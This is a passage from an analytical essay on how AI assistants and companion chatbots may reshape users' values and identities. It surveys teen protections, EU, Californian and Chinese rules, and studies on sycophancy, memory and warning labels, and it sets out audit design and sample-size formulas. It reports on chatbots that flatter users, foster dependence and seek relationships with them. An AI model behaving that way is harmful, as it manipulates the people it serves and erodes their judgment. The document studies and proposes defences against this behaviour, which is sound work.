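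Ruling out aims would also leave much of the problem untouched at both companies. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), its account of Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, reports that the potential for conversations to undermine users' judgment appears to be increasing, although nobody had asked for that.

### Rules for teenagers

Companies have written more detailed rules for users like Noor. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company clarified its principles on how a model should relate to teenagers.

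On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of its chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company automatically moves users into it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reported that this version restricts romantic and sexual conversations and doesn't suggest that it has personal feelings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called emotional overreliance on AI "a really common thing" among young people. Character.AI had gone further in November 2025, when it stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18.

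These rules apply the public-goods rule in a limited way. OpenAI has decided, without waiting for Noor to ask, that she should have people to turn to besides a chatbot. The aim is easy to defend because it is public, concerns a child and protects her access to other influences without requiring a view about what sort of person she should be.

A developer can adopt an excellent rule about identity and still release a product that breaks it. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media had tested the new version and found that safeguards OpenAI had promised were not working as described.

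### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI outright. The ban has several conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
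- the person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a regulator need not prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, although "purposefully" still applies to the techniques. The harm threshold excludes much of what this debate is about. After six months with the retraining firm's assistant, Joyce no longer thinks of herself as a nurse, but she hasn't resigned. On a plain reading, she has not yet taken a decision that harmed anyone, so the ban would not cover the change in her identity. If she later gave up a secure post and fell ill or into debt, the firm's legal position would be much worse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

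A separate ban in the same article covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. This ban could protect Noor even from non-manipulative techniques, but it too applies only when significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The Act's introductory text allows psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent, so European law comes close to the request rule, at least for therapy.

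California regulates AI companions more through warnings and safety procedures than through limits on influence. Its Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and they must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. An operator could meet all of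 these duties even if its companion taught Lena to despise her family.

China's approach comes closest to regulating aims. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction and dependence. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a provider offered emotional companionship to a minor. A companion built to become Noor's only confidant would break the rule on design goals even if nobody could show that it had harmed her. It is less clear whether Priya's coach would break the rule, because that would depend on whether officials thought that influencing a user's psychology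 at her own request amounted to controlling it.

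## Designing a system and checking its effect on users

Even with rules about what a system should aim for, a developer has many smaller decisions to make. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant learns what happened to her and decides to rebuild the product. It wants the next user like Ruth to get her worksheets, and some sympathy on a bad evening, without that evening affecting every answer until September. It has no interest in keeping teachers in the profession.

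### What to reward

The easiest training signal to collect is what users think of a reply straight after reading it. These ratings are plentiful and expose replies that are rude or plainly wrong, but they also favour replies that agree with the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective version of an assistant an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, and gave the ordinary version, which was already fairly sycophantic, 4.41. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies also made people more eager to use the assistant again and less willing to repair a conflict.

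The company could ask for ratings later instead. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. The gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People found the warmer versions no more helpful over the month, so a company that trained on first-day ratings would have overvalued warmth.

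But later ratings come from people the system may already have changed. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points keener on future AI companionship by the end of the month, even though those versions had become less appealing. It is therefore safer to block a release because of a poor late rating than to choose one because of a high rating. For training, the company could rely more on whether replies were accurate and completed the task, as judged partly by people other than the user.

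### Memory and what the user sees of it

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users. Only 4% followed a message with words such as "remember" or "store". About half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and 84% had a direct basis in what the user had written. Invented entries are therefore a smaller problem than entries that accurately record what a user wrote one evening but are a poor guide to that user months later.

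Leaving out memory would prevent this, but she would have to explain her timetable every time. Kirk and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. Participants easily noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how much they liked the model, how attached they became or how well they felt. It did make them see the AI as slightly more like a friend. The trial did not track values, so it can't show that memory is harmless in a case like Ruth's.

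The wording of notes also matters. To produce memory profiles, Jain and colleagues instructed a model to keep "key personality information", which makes the model more likely to record remarks as personality traits. The company could instead store a narrower note that includes the date and occasion, such as "14 January, after an inspection: said she sometimes thinks of going freelance", and could set it to expire.

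Choosing how a system learns about its users also involves a trade-off. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that inferring traits from behaviour makes profiling more likely, while relying on users' explicit ratings reinforces their existing biases more.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already let users switch memory off, delete individual memories or open a temporary chat. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?* that users have to choose a temporary chat before they start. Someone who sits down to write a worksheet may not expect to need one. The researchers collected 179 incidents in which people had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. They then built FENCE, a tool that lets users pick categories once. After that, it uses conversations in those categories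 for the current reply but keeps them out of memory.

Fifteen people who tried both FENCE and ordinary deletion found FENCE more usable, more trustworthy and clearer about what the system would remember. A rule about emotional disclosures could have let Ruth's complaint shape that evening's answer without affecting later conversations. However, FENCE by default excludes the whole conversation from memory, including the worksheets. The test was small, and it measured participants' opinions of the tool, not its effect on how they saw themselves.

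### Agreeableness

Leuenberger proposes adjustable levels of agreeableness for AI assistants, since people need different things. Moira, who wants to stop drinking, may want an assistant that argues with her, while someone who has just lost a parent may not.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) doubt that letting users choose a chatbot's style will protect them enough. In their study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, largely because it seemed to understand them best. In the same researchers' three-week trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They did not start rating themselves higher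 relative to the average person, so this trial gives more reason to worry about users' relationships than about inflated self-images.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested sliders that let 60 people adjust eight of a chatbot's traits, including subservience. Participants valued the control and reported greater trust. However, they were discussing invented situations, and greater trust is a doubtful benefit if the chatbot's influence stays the same.

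The middle setting on a slider isn't necessarily safe either. Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, because the most intense version put them off. Seeking a relationship with users differs from agreeing with them, but a company could easily label the most compelling setting "balanced" on a slider for either. It would do better to let Ruth adjust the assistant's tone while keeping its facts and main objections the same at every setting.

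Designers can also add warning labels, but the results of two large experiments on them seem to conflict. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but had no significant effect on whether they thought they were in the right or intended to make amends. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans whom a chatbot tried to persuade about politics. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48%.

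The chatbots in the political experiments mostly argued against what people already thought, and a warned person can argue back, whereas someone told they were right all along has nothing to argue against. The results of the political and label experiments may also be closer than they look. Halving the persuasion in the political experiments meant a difference of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an effect as absent only if they could rule out an effect size (d) of 0.15 or more, but for people's sense of being in the right, their data were compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2. A label costs little, but the company shouldn't use one as a reason to leave the chatbot's replies unchanged.

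### Asking for the user's own view

Buijsman and colleagues propose protecting autonomy partly through role specification, which means deciding which parts of a task belong to the person and which to the AI. They recommend giving each a separate job, because people are bad at correcting work that a machine has already done. They cite a breast cancer screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This approach found more cancers with less work. In another study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft.

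For Ruth, this would mean writing down what she wants from her working life before the assistant offers any considerations. It could then work out her pension and look up freelance rates. The order matters because *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) warns that users may mistake arguments a chatbot introduced for their own clarified views. Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were no less susceptible to its influence. A dated paragraph in Ruth's own words would at least show her which reasons she started with.

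Buijsman and colleagues also recommend positive friction, small interruptions that make people reflect on what they value. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a similar idea. Before writing with an AI, some participants saw a description of the AI's values, and one group saw it compared with their own answers to a values questionnaire. According to the title, this reduced reliance on the AI, although people who rely on it less may still absorb its priorities. Based on a survey of 344 Character.AI users, *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* proposes prompts for reflection and repeated requests for consent in companion apps.

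Stating a view can also make it harder to change. If the assistant had asked Ruth on the night of the inspection whether teaching was part of who she was, she might have typed "no" and felt bound by that answer. The company could reserve such questions for large decisions and ask them again a week later.

### Pointing out a change

A defeater mechanism gives users a reason to doubt a system's output when they need one. Buijsman and colleagues describe software that estimates from purchase records whether a patient is addicted to opioids. The software may count painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a second system could point out prescriptions from a vet. Ruth's assistant could similarly tell her that most of its notes about her job date from the week of the inspection, or that in March she called a field trip the best day of her year.

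It could also point out a change in Ruth herself. If people can judge a new value only once they notice it, as Buijsman and colleagues argue, this would let her judge the change. But telling Ruth that she has become more independent also influences her, because it gives her another label to live up to. It would be safer to show her two of her own statements side by side, with their dates, and ask whether she had noticed the difference. These comparisons should be rare, since a convert like Clara would reasonably resent a monthly reminder that she used not to believe.

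Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for defeaters and positive friction is still lacking. The company could start gathering some by showing notices to a random half of the users whose statements had changed, and later asking both halves how settled they felt. It could watch for failures of the other measures at the same time.

| Design choice | Sign of failure | How to look for it |
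|---|---|---|
| Reward | People want the product more while liking it less | Ask about both every week. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants showed this pattern |
| Memory | A note about work changes an answer about family | Ask the same question with and without the note, and again after deleting it |
| Agreeableness | Both sides of a quarrel hear that they are right | Submit the same dispute from each person's point of view |
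| Asking for a view | Users answer in the assistant's own phrases | Compare their wording with its earlier replies |
| Pointing out a change | Users accept every notice | Count how often they correct one |

The test for deletion is necessary because a chatbot may only temporarily suppress a memory that a user has asked it to delete (Future of Privacy Forum, *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*).

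### An audit, step by step

None of the tests of these measures was designed to measure what people identified with, so the company needs to run a trial of its own product.

1. Write down the main outcome before the trial starts, for example the priority people give to self-direction. An auditor who tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has happened.
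2. Give everyone a baseline questionnaire on their values and how they see themselves. It should also ask which roles they would feel diminished without, and which of their wishes they would rather not have.
3. Assign people at random to versions of the assistant, such as the current one and one with dated notes that expire.
4. Add a comparison group that suits the question. The same assistant without memory shows what memory contributes. Only a group without any assistant shows whether the product changes people at all.
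5. Repeat the questionnaire one day, two weeks and three months after the period of use ends, with fresh questions each time.
6. Interview some participants from every group about whether they recognise the change in their answers and accept it.

The follow-up after one day avoids measuring the mood left by the last conversation. The one after two weeks lets the auditor compare the results with existing experiments on moral judgment. The one after three months gives people time to act on a new priority or drop it.

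Questionnaires also need a check against behaviour. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did had also reported much more sadness at parting than the others, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. An audit of Ruth's assistant might count how many users had applied for a new job or dropped a weekly commitment.

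In the interviews, a researcher who doesn't know which group a person was in could show them their first and last answers and ask what they make of the difference. The researcher could then show them the stored notes and some of the assistant's replies, and ask again. If the person accepts the change at first but rejects it after seeing how it came about, the change fails Christman's test. Interviewing the comparison group matters because people can find an explanation for almost any change in themselves, even one that is only noise in the questionnaire.

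### How many people an audit needs

For a simple comparison of two averages, the number of people in each group depends on the smallest effect the company wants to detect, measured as Cohen's d:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. The formula includes the 2 because both averages are uncertain. An effect of 0.4 needs about 98 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570. Ibrahim and colleagues planned their label experiment to detect a d of 0.15 and recruited 700 people per group, close to the 698 the formula gives.

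These are the numbers of participants who must finish the trial, so the company would have to recruit more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89% of participants finished. At that rate, the company would have to recruit about 1,760 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1. If only 39% finished, as in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, it would have to recruit about 4,030. If first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number who must finish by about half, to roughly 800 per group.

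An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the assistant shifts 2% of users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the formula gives a required sample of about 39,000 people per group. The auditor should also compare how many people in each group changed a great deal and, with their permission, read some of their conversations.

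### What an audit can miss

Interviews are a poor way to discover changes in users, because people often don't notice how they have changed. Teng and colleagues concluded that participants were largely unaware of the measured shifts in their moral judgment. A randomized comparison can detect a change that nobody noticed, but only as a difference between groups. If Ruth took part, she could not learn from it whether she would have stayed in teaching without the assistant.

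Three months is also short compared with the time Ruth took to change, but longer monitoring increases the risk to privacy. An audit of values collects what people think about their faith, their marriage and their work, and keeps it long enough to compare. A record detailed enough to show how Ruth changes would also help a firm that wanted to change her. The company could restrict the audit to volunteers, have outside researchers hold the answers, and delete conversations after scoring them. However, volunteers may differ from people who refuse, and those with the most to hide may be among the easiest to influence. The Future of Privacy Forum also suggests processing data on the user's own device, though this may not work for systems that draw on a lot of context.

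### The risk of freezing users' values

If an audit finds a shift, the company might penalise the system in training for any measured change in its users. It would then need a reference point for measuring change. Suppose Ruth gave independence a weight of 0.3 in January, on a scale from 0 to 1, and would have reached 0.5 by September without any assistant. If the penalty grows with her distance from her January weight, the system scores best by keeping her at 0.3, and training will favour replies that talk her out of a change she was making for her own reasons. If the company instead uses the comparison group's average, say 0.35, the system scores best by keeping her close to the typical teacher. The right reference point is the weight Ruth would have reached without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

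Buijsman and colleagues suggest systems that adapt to each user's values and so "shift" themselves instead of the user. This would help people whose values differ from the American ones that many models reflect. But such systems need up-to-date information about the user. An assistant that adapts to the values Ruth held last year will also hold her back.

If an assistant freezes users' identities or values, an audit will find less change among those users than in the comparison group. A company that looked only for extra change would count this as a success, so the audit should test for differences in both directions. The auditor should also check whether the amount of change still varies from person to person in the assistant group.

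Using the audit's results to start an investigation is safer than feeding them back into training as a score. Suppose users like Ruth had moved towards independence by 0.1 standard deviations. If the company found from the interviews and notes that the assistant had kept returning to one bad evening, it should fix the notes. If it found that these users had moved because they learned their pensions were safe, it should leave the assistant alone.
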